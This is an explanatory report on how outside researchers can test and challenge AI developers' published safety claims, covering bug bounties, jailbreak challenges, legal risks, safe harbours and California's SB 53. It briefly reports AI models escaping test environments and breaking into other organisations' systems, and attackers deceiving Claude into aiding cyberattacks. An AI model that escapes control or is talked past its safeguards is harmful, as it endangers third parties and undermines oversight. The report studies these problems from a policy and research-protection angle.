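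To qualify for a reward, an attack must make the hijacked agent misbehave in at least 50% of attempts. This threshold is a sensible way to filter out flukes when the company wants to address the most reliable attacks first, but it would be the wrong standard for checking a published number. If a system card stated that an agent resists 99% of such attacks, an attack that succeeded 20% of the time could be strong evidence against that figure, depending on which attacks the figure covered, but it would not qualify for a reward.

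OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible problem with clear steps to address it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that since November the company's security bounty has offered a base payment of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical bug. Bonuses can raise that to $172,000, about 23 times the safety maximum. Some gap is reasonable because a break-in at OpenAI could expose many people's data, but judging by Google's experience with higher rewards, $7,500 may be too little to attract careful tests of safety claims.

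OpenAI's staff decide whether a report is valid, which of the two programmes it belongs to, and what to pay. SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the security bounty's rules with some additions. Those rules have required finders to keep the details confidential until OpenAI allows their release. OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers also asks finders of security vulnerabilities not to publicise them while it works on a fix, and promises to agree a publication date with them afterwards. This arrangement works only if there is a fix to wait for. If OpenAI rejects a report as out of scope, the finder may not know whether they must still keep it confidential.

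OpenAI also pays for jailbreaks in private through its Bio Bounty, which rewards a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a preset biosafety challenge. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement in an earlier round covered every prompt, answer, finding and message (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025).

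As with other dangerous jailbreaks, only the method needs to stay secret, but under these terms only OpenAI can announce that somebody defeated the safeguard.

### Anthropic's bounties for breaking a safeguard

Anthropic's safeguard bounties come closest to paying people to disprove a safety claim, because the company defines in advance what counts as a failure. The bounties cover its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

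In an early round in August 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of a prototype in which participants had to find one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, about 16 hours each on average, and none succeeded.

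Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two used several different jailbreaks.

The two tests used different versions of the filter, so the public result did not prove the earlier one false. But a reader who knew only about the 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attempts would have been overconfident in the method. Both results are public because Anthropic chose to publish them.

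Later in 2025, Anthropic used another bounty to test whether the filters could help it meet ASL-3, a protection level its safety framework requires for more dangerous models. The bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, first on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then, in a successor programme, on Claude Opus 4. Participation was by invitation, though the successor also accepted reports of jailbreaks found circulating on public platforms. By 2026 the maximum had risen to $35,000 for new techniques that obtain detailed answers to a preset list of harmful biological questions.

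A successful entry in such a bounty is direct evidence about a claim in the company's safety framework. But Anthropic picks the claim, writes the questions and grades the answers. Someone who doubts a different claim in the same framework can't use the bounty to challenge it.

Anthropic has a separate bounty on HackerOne for ordinary security bugs, but it doesn't reward reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the problem. An employee who knows that a safety review never happened has no steps to reproduce. But Piao and colleagues quote a policy in which Anthropic says it seeks "any reports on model safety concerns" in Claude. This is broader than anything in OpenAI's announcement and gives people somewhere to report a problem, even if they aren't paid for it.

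### Google's scope rules

Google divides prompt-based attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its AI bounty, according to Longpre and colleagues. It sends the fourth, in which the model produces content that breaks the rules, to other channels.

Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's reasons. The first is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", so it doesn't harm anyone else. The second is that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. These are good reasons not to treat each jailbreak as a security emergency, but they have little to do with whether a published statement is true. If Google wrote that a product blocks a type of request, the claim would be false even if every failure stayed in the tester's own session. If a safeguard can't be made complete, that is a reason to describe it carefully.

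Google has a separate reward programme for abuse risks, which it describes as "often inherent to product features". This is true of many products, but a company could use the phrase to excuse a missing safeguard by calling it a feature.

### Three questions for each channel

The table shows whether each channel would accept a report, with no exploit attached, that a published statement is false, whether the finder may publish, and who decides.

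| Channel | Would it accept the report? | May the finder publish? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Only if there is a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix | When OpenAI authorises it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | No | No, under the non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI |
| Anthropic safeguard bounty | No, it pays for jailbreaks | Depends on the terms of the invitation | Anthropic |
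| Anthropic security form | Not as a vulnerability, though Anthropic invites safety concerns | There is a route to publication | Anthropic |
| Google AI bounty | No, unless it also describes an attack within scope | There is a route to publication | Google |
| AI Incident Database, AIAAIC | Possibly, if there has been harm, news coverage or a controversy | Yes | Editors decide what to list, but not whether the developer's statement is true |

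None of the companies offers an appeal to outsiders of the kind that Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would add.

### One report, two programmes

Suppose a developer's system card states that a filter screens questions about dangerous biology in all its products. A tester has 50 harmless textbook questions about viruses that the filter mistakenly blocks in the chat app, and enters them in the developer's coding tool, which answers them all. The most likely explanation is that the coding tool has no filter.

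The tester should probably report this privately first, since publishing it would show attackers which product to use. The report would not fit any of the three main areas under rules like those of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, because no agent has harmed anyone, no proprietary information has leaked, and no account control has failed. Staff might then treat it as a way around a content policy and reject it because all the answers were harmless.

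The tester's best chance is the case-by-case clause. Switching on the filter is an obvious, discrete fix. The path to harm is less direct, because the tester has shown that dangerous questions would probably get through but hasn't asked any. A sensible reviewer might accept that reasoning, but the rules don't require it.

The tester could strengthen the report by asking the coding tool for real help with a pathogen. That would be dangerous, and the finding would then count as a biological jailbreak, which belongs in the private programme. The tester would have to apply, sign the non-disclosure agreement and defeat the preset challenge on a model within scope. A tester who succeeded could earn $50,000 but could no longer tell the card's readers that the statement was wrong.

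Under rules like Anthropic's, the report would stop even earlier. The safeguard bounty is for people who get past the filter, and here there is no filter. The security form would also be a poor fit because nobody has broken into anything, although the tester could easily supply the reproducible steps. The broader invitation to report safety concerns would probably get the finding to someone who could act on it, but that person would decide alone whether the card was false, overstated or merely out of date.

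Either developer might well switch on the filter within days, since this takes little effort and avoids a dangerous gap. The tester might also get a reward. But a bounty programme normally closes a report once the product works, and customers who had relied on the card in the meantime might never learn that the filter was missing.

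## Legal risks for researchers and the safe harbours on offer

The tester with the unfiltered coding tool could make the case with harmless questions, but most tests of a safety claim require asking a model for things its developer forbids. In the United States, anyone who does this has to consider two anti-hacking laws, the developer's terms of service and, for some content, criminal law that has no exception for research. Publishing the result carries a separate risk, because a company can sue over the accusation as well as the testing. Account bans are better documented than lawsuits, and AI developers seem to have rarely sued outside testers, so nobody knows how courts would treat most of these situations.

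### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. For years, courts disagreed about whether using a computer in a way its owner had prohibited broke this law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not violated the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering files or other areas that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

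On that reading, an ordinary jailbreak is probably legal under the CFAA, because the tester has an account and is sending prompts to a model that every customer can use. An attack that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files is much closer to entering an off-limits area. The Court also left open whether a limit has to be technical, like a password, or whether a contract could set it, so a developer could still argue that its terms of service put some uses of the model off limits.

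The law is less favourable to a tester whose account the developer has closed. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A tester who opens a second account after a ban could face the same argument, although the case predates *Van Buren*.

Testers increasingly have AI agents send their prompts, and a recent case helps show who is responsible for what the agents do. On 4 August 2026 the same appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, reports that the court found that the user was probably the one accessing Amazon's site and that the agent was only a tool.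 A tester who tells an agent to send 5,000 prompts would presumably be responsible for all of them. The court limited its ruling to the CFAA and a similar California law, so Amazon can still pursue contract claims.

### Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In 2000, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues defeated several music watermarks in a contest set up by the recording industry. They withdrew their paper from a conference in April 2001 after the industry warned them by letter that publishing it could expose them to action under the DMCA, and they presented it four months later. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that companies have often used the law to retaliate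 against researchers.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers requested one for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, which includes tests for bias, misinformation and other problems that may be unrelated to security. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in favour of protecting AI research, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, also backed an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office turned the request down.

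The reasoning was more favourable to researchers than the result. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, concluded that the harm researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An exemption from section 1201 can't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The Office's general counsel added that the NTIA looks more at policy, whereas the Office must work within what the statute allows.

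The Office also described three common techniques that do not, by themselves, violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists them:

- using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how many requests a person can send in a given time

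These techniques cover most of what someone needs to test a published refusal rate. Ellis concluded that researchers could now use them without fear of reprisal under the DMCA. This is slightly too strong, because the Office declined to grant an exemption and gave only its view of the law, which a judge could reject. A researcher who breaks encryption to inspect a model for bias probably still faces legal risk, since the security exemption may not cover that purpose. The second technique may also be lawful under section 1201 but still risky under the CFAA.

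The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemption reviews. In a notice of 28 October 2026, it said it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security exemption, which four petitions asked it to renew, should remain in place. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with supporters' evidence due on 7 December. The deadline for new petitions passed in August, so anyone who wants AI research covered has to argue for it within one of those classes or wait another three years. An exemption for AI research would remove only a small part of the risk if the Office was right about where the harm comes from.

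### Terms of service and account bans

Contract law covers much more conduct than either statute. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney as companies whose terms often prohibit research into their models' weaknesses. A researcher who breaks those terms may not have committed a crime, but the company can close their account or sue for breach of contract.

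Copying public data can break a website's user agreement even if it doesn't violate the CFAA. In 2022, an appeals court held that the data company hiQ probably hadn't violated the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn then won a ruling that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

After The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the company said in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT into reproducing articles, using deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the product to look for copied work. OpenAI did not sue over the prompts, but its accusation shows how a developer might describe a test whose results it dislikes.

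Banning a researcher costs a company less than suing and doesn't require going to court. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator produced near copies of film stills, often from prompts that didn't name the film. Midjourney banned him, then banned the two other accounts he opened to finish the work. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban for users who try to violate copyright. Those terms could cover Southen's testing if his purpose is ignored.

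Bans also make it harder to disprove a claimed failure rate. In the earlier example, a developer claimed that its model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a tester planned to send 500. Suppose the true rate is 4%. With all 500 prompts, the tester would have about a 98% chance of finding 12 or more failures, which would be strong evidence against the claim. If an automatic system closes the account after 50 prompts, three failures would be fairly strong evidence, since three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the claim were true. But the tester would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding that many. Automatic bans could therefore make a false figure much harder to challenge, even if the developer never looks at the research.

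Companies allow some people to run such tests. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects members of an outside testing network by application and commissions their work, and some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Such a network is useful for finding problems before release, but it doesn't help a critic whom OpenAI hasn't chosen, or who wants to test a claim that OpenAI hasn't asked anyone to check.

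### Content that nobody may possess

US federal law punishes people for possessing sexual images of children only if they do so knowingly. People sometimes call this a "strict liability" crime, but that term means a person can be guilty without knowing the relevant facts. A researcher's good purpose is still no excuse, and the law has no general exception for testing. It also covers computer-generated images that look like a real child. There is a narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police.

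A tester therefore can't safely check a claim that an image generator never produces such material, because a test that disproved the claim would create evidence of a crime. A promise from the developer wouldn't help, because a company can't authorise anyone to break criminal law.

Researchers have sometimes found indirect methods. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. He compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and had a Canadian child protection centre that is allowed to handle such material check the matches. He found more than 1,000 confirmed images without looking at them. The method works on known images in a training set but not on newly generated images, which have no fingerprints on file.

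In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child safety organisations test whether models can produce abuse images. That is probably the best solution for this kind of claim, though it excludes ordinary testers. The list of authorised bodies would have to include some that the developer doesn't pay.

### Accusing a company in public

A report that a developer's safety claim is false accuses the developer of misleading people, and may suggest that it did so on purpose, whereas a report of a server bug is mostly about code. The company can sue for defamation. In the United States, it has to prove that the statement was false, and a prominent company generally also has to prove that the critic knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, the critic has to prove that the statement was true, although the company must first show that the statement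 caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss.

The distinction between a false claim and a lie therefore matters legally too. A finder who has kept the records can easily defend the statement "The card gives a 1% failure rate, and 20 of our 500 attempts succeeded." But a finder who has only the public product can't support the statement "The company lied about its testing," because it is a claim about what someone knew.

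In 2016, the pacemaker manufacturer St. Jude Medical sued the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters for defamation. MedSec had found weaknesses in St. Jude's devices and taken them to Muddy Waters instead of reporting them to the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, then published the findings. University of Michigan researchers found that some of the published evidence didn't prove what it was supposed to, but in January 2017 the US medical device regulator confirmed that St. Jude's home monitoring equipment had a vulnerability that could let an attacker reach a patient's implant. The lawsuit ended in 2018 without a trial. MedSec's financial motive made it less sympathetic than most people who report flaws, but a volunteer could just as easily publish a report that is right about the main point and wrong about part of the evidence.

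A company can also sue a critic without claiming that the criticism was false. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the site. X alleged that the group had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically, but did not allege defamation. It demanded compensation for losing advertisers who left after reading the reports. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He applied a California law that lets defendants end such lawsuits early. X appealed. Critics in states without a similar law could face years of legal costs even if they win.

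Companies can also use trade secret claims to suppress a report. In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology and a researcher to take down an article and code describing an iPhone weakness. Magnet Forensics, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, alleged that the work came from a secret method the researcher had seen while working as its contractor. Paradigm Shift maintains that the research was independent. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out that existing safe harbours aim to protect researchers from claims under anti-hacking laws and don't cover trade secret or contract claims. Outside evaluators with confidential access to a model face a similar risk. Even if they used only the public product to disprove a safety claim, the developer could allege that they had relied on what they learned under contract.

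### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics can also be drawn into a lawsuit between other parties. In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against Elon Musk, who was suing to stop it from changing its corporate structure.

One recipient was Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Another was The Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company had asked for the group's funding records and its communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional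 offices and former employees. He later said insurers had declined to cover the group because of the dispute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said publicly that the company sent the subpoenas to find out who was funding several groups that had opposed its restructuring soon after Musk sued, and whether they were coordinating with him. Encode had also filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

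The explanation is plausible for questions about Musk's money, especially in Encode's case, but much less convincing as a reason to ask for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great". None of this proves that OpenAI meant to punish its critics, and the reports don't suggest that anyone received a subpoena for testing a model. But a small group has to pay a lawyer to answer even a legitimate subpoena, and sources may stop talking to it if their messages could end up with the company. A promise not to sue researchers wouldn't prevent this, because a company can subpoena critics without suing them.

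### Evidence that researchers hold back

The best-known figure on deterrence comes from a survey that an NTIA working group published in 2016. Of 414 security researchers, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a vulnerability. Because the question was about reporting, researchers who cited legal threats might still have done the research and published it without warning the vendor. Respondents also described what they might do rather than what they had done.

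Respondents chose whether to take part, and the working group was promoting coordinated disclosure, so it is unsurprising that 92% of respondents said they generally used some form of it. The 60% figure could be too high if people with strong views about legal threats were more likely to answer, or too low because people who had given up security research over such threats were less likely to see the survey. The figure is good evidence that the fear was common among active researchers, but it doesn't measure how many reports vendors never received.

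There seems to be no comparable survey of people who test AI models. A 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, who later proposed the common report form, is often cited instead, but it examined companies' policies. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the study covered seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The brief adds that companies often block safety research through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes this as an implicit threat to ban anyone who demonstrates a safety flaw.

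In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers fear losing their accounts, which had happened at many companies, and worry that breaking a company's rules could keep them from being hired there later. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, but they had every reason to agree with it, so their number is weak evidence of how common the fear is. A safe harbour can't address the worry about jobs, which is plausible because a handful of AI developers employ much of the field. The worry is also unusual, since few people who find a bug in a web browser hope to work for its maker.

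Newer evidence comes mostly from software. The bounty hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed in 2023 valued legal safe harbours, but they were mostly people who had succeeded despite the risks. A useful study of AI testers would ask a random sample of researchers who have published safety papers which tests they had abandoned and why, then compare their answers with companies' records of suspended accounts.

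### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors that they should decline to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy also discourages charges based only on a breach of a website's terms. It binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law and companies can still sue. Under the policy's own terms, a defendant can't enforce it in court.

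The policy may also not cover research such as tests for bias or flattery, which don't clearly concern security. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The copyright exemption is also limited to security research, and anyone relying on it can still be liable under other laws, including the CFAA.

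### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap by announcing standard wording that companies can adopt for their own AI systems. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith AI research as authorised and promises not to sue or report the researcher for it, even if the research bypassed technical protections. If someone else sues, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith.

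The wording covers testing or evaluating an AI system for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include most behaviour that contradicts a system card. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. Withholding findings until the company pays, or copying the model to build a competing product, may disqualify the researcher. A researcher who shows customers that a safeguard is weaker than advertised should meet the standard, but the company could argue that the real purpose was to embarrass it.

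The statement doesn't mention account bans. It exempts researchers from terms of service that would interfere with their work, though only "on a limited basis". A company would have little reason to ban someone for breaking a rule it had waived, but bans are often automatic, and the statement doesn't require the company to reopen an account. The protection also covers only research reported to the company while its programme is active, so a tester who goes straight to the press may not be protected.

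The safe harbour doesn't mention publication either, so a promise not to sue over "research" might not stop a lawsuit over what the researcher said about it. HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, adds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practice, but little has been established for AI testing so far. The guide also says that new programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to switch on the AI version themselves.

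### What individual companies promise

Most of the safe harbours that companies offer come from software security. GitHub treats research that follows its bounty rules as authorised under the CFAA and the DMCA, and waives any DMCA claim against the researcher. IBM (2025) covers good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which excludes most false statements about how a model behaves.

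Anthropic's disclosure policy similarly defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists, according to CyberScoop. Both conditions suit software bugs, but someone checking a published refusal rate may not be looking for a vulnerability. One successful jailbreak is also enough to prove a vulnerability, but it can't show that the rate is wrong.

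Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Its terms also prohibit them from revealing that a vulnerability exists, to the public or any third party, without notice from the company. If that rule applied to a false claim, readers would keep relying on the claim until Anthropic agreed to a disclosure date. Some evaluators now refuse to give advance notice to developers that lack an adequate safe harbour.

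*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a proposal by Longpre and colleagues published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, would go further than any of these. It describes two voluntary commitments by companies. The legal commitment would protect good-faith research that follows established disclosure practice, and the technical one would protect the researcher's account. Both would cover testing for every kind of undesirable output that a company's terms prohibit, so a tester checking for hate speech would have the same protection as one looking for stolen passwords.

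### European rules

The European text closest to that proposal is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing what they find. Evaluators have to respect users' data, avoid serious risks to public safety and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would make a severe risk worse.

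This covers both bans and publication, which the American promises don't clearly do. But it protects evaluators the company gives access to, and the company sets the criteria for applicants, so someone with an ordinary account may not qualify. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

National laws in Europe mainly protect people who look for security vulnerabilities. Since 2023, Belgium has allowed anyone to look for them in Belgian organisations' systems without permission, provided that they do no more than necessary, report quickly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's consent before publishing. A draft law that Latvia opened for comment in July 2026 would permit similar research on important services. Its protection depends partly on what happens to the system, so even a careful researcher could lose protection if a fragile server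 crashed. Latvia's ministry says that organisations couldn't use their own programme rules to narrow researchers' rights.

Britain's proposed defence is narrower still. It would apply only to British nationals with a professional accreditation that about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity workers hold. They would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without confirming it, so they couldn't measure a failure rate. In September 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that a House of Lords committee had yet to reach an amendment that would require the government to review whether researchers need a statutory defence.

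| Protection | Who is bound | Research covered | Account bans | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | Good-faith security research | No | No protection from lawsuits |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Companies that adopt it, for their own systems | Good-faith AI research reported to the company | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Anthropic | Testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability | No clear protection | Allowed, but Anthropic coordinates the timing |
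| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign the safety chapter | Tests by evaluators with access under the code | Yes | Yes, usually within 30 business days |
| Belgian law | Belgian authorities | Finding and reporting vulnerabilities | No | Only with the national centre's consent |

None of these protects a finder from every lawsuit over an accusation, and none stops a subpoena in a case between other parties.

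### New state laws on AI

American states have passed laws on advanced AI without adding protection for researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, by disclose.io (August 2026), examined ten bills from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

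The bills could indirectly affect people who use a model to test other systems, such as a security consultant who asks a chatbot to analyse a client's network. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, usually ones that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No ordinary security test comes near that threshold. But a developer that has to show it is managing the risk may block anything that looks like hacking, because it can't tell from a prompt who authorised the work. disclose.io acknowledges that this effect on developers is an inference. Developers already blocked such requests before the bills existed, and no bill orders them to.

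disclose.io would add a sentence to each bill stating that developers need not restrict good-faith security research on systems the user has permission to test. It also recommends Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which covers only unauthorised access. Both ideas would help the consultant. They would do little for someone testing whether the chatbot's own refusals match its system card, who would need a clause about claims and accounts. Some of the bills do protect employees who report wrongdoing, but those clauses don't extend to outside testers.

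### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive tests. NIST warns in its draft guidance on misuse, which disclose.io quotes, that developers may be unable to distinguish security research from an attack without more context. Attackers could exploit a safe harbour that let people switch off safeguards by declaring good faith.

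Tests can also expose the personal data of people who never agreed to take part. The researchers who made ChatGPT repeat its training data obtained real people's contact details, and an attack on an AI agent may expose another customer's email. The usual safeguard is to require researchers to stop when they see personal data, keep no more than they need and delete it afterwards, as the EU code does.

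Developers have also had trouble controlling authorised tests. After models escaped their test environments in July 2026 and broke into systems at three organisations, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. It then required testers of models with reduced safeguards to work in a sealed environment with no internet access by default. OpenAI and Google give their strongest cyber tools only to people they have vetted, and neither has published its criteria. Vetting works better than relying on what applicants say about themselves, but it favours people backed by an employer or university, and a company can use it to exclude its critics.

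These arguments are much stronger against removing safeguards for a tester than against protecting the account of someone who leaves them on. Testing a published refusal rate requires leaving the safeguards on. If the filter works, the tester gets refusals and nobody is harmed. If it fails, an attacker could have got the same answer, and banning the tester doesn't fix the filter.

A developer could limit its risk by asking testers to register an account and a test plan in advance, by capping the number of prompts, and by excluding subjects such as biological weapons. Registration would also prove that the tester had fixed the plan before seeing results. However, a developer that knows the tester's account could apply a stricter filter to it than to others. An independent body could hold the register instead and reveal the account only if the developer's systems suspended it. The developer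 could then check the plan before making the ban permanent.

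## Cases in which an AI safety claim was publicly contested

Several of the best-documented disputes over AI safety claims began without anyone testing a model, so the legal risks that testers face hardly mattered. One began when a watchdog group compared two of a company's documents. In another, the victim of a cyberattack was the first outsider to notice a problem. None of these disputes has yet led to a court ruling that a developer's statement was false.

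### What California's law forbids

California's SB 53 makes some false safety claims illegal. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. "Materially" limits the ban to errors that matter, as it does in securities law.

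The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A press officer who sincerely repeats a test result without asking whether anyone ran the test could be acting in good faith but not reasonably. A critic can use test records to show that a statement was wrong, but the state may also have to show what the company knew or should have checked.

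Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law would therefore not cover OLMo's legal advice or a false claim that a chatbot gives candid feedback.

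Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also summarise the risk assessments required by the framework and give the results, which they can do in a system card. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This should make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, although the Act doesn't require the list of every change that Zhu proposed.

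The good-faith exemption covers only statements. A large developer that fails to follow its framework has broken the law even if it honestly misread the rule, so this violation may be easier to prove than a misleading statement.

The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, so a customer, competitor or tester who proves a statement false can't take the developer to court under the Act.

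Members of the public have two channels, and neither is well suited to reporting a false statement. Developers must publish a way for people to contact them, but the Act doesn't require them to reply. Anyone can also report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but a false statement doesn't count as one. The office must review developers' reports but not the public's. Even a model's escape from control counts only if it kills or injures someone, causes harm on a catastrophic scale, or involves the model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

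An earlier version of the bill was considerably stronger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also made developers' assessments of risks from internal use confidential and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The last two changes mattered within a year, when models OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

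### Employees who report a false claim

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act, such as a misleading statement. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. Contracts that prevent these reports are also unlawful.

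Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

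In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports criticism that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. The criticism is stronger for contractors than for staff. The new protections don't cover an engineer outside the safety team who learns that a promised review never happened, but SB 53 preserves an older California law that protects employees in general when they report violations to the authorities. Legislators removed contractors from the new protections altogether, even though developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

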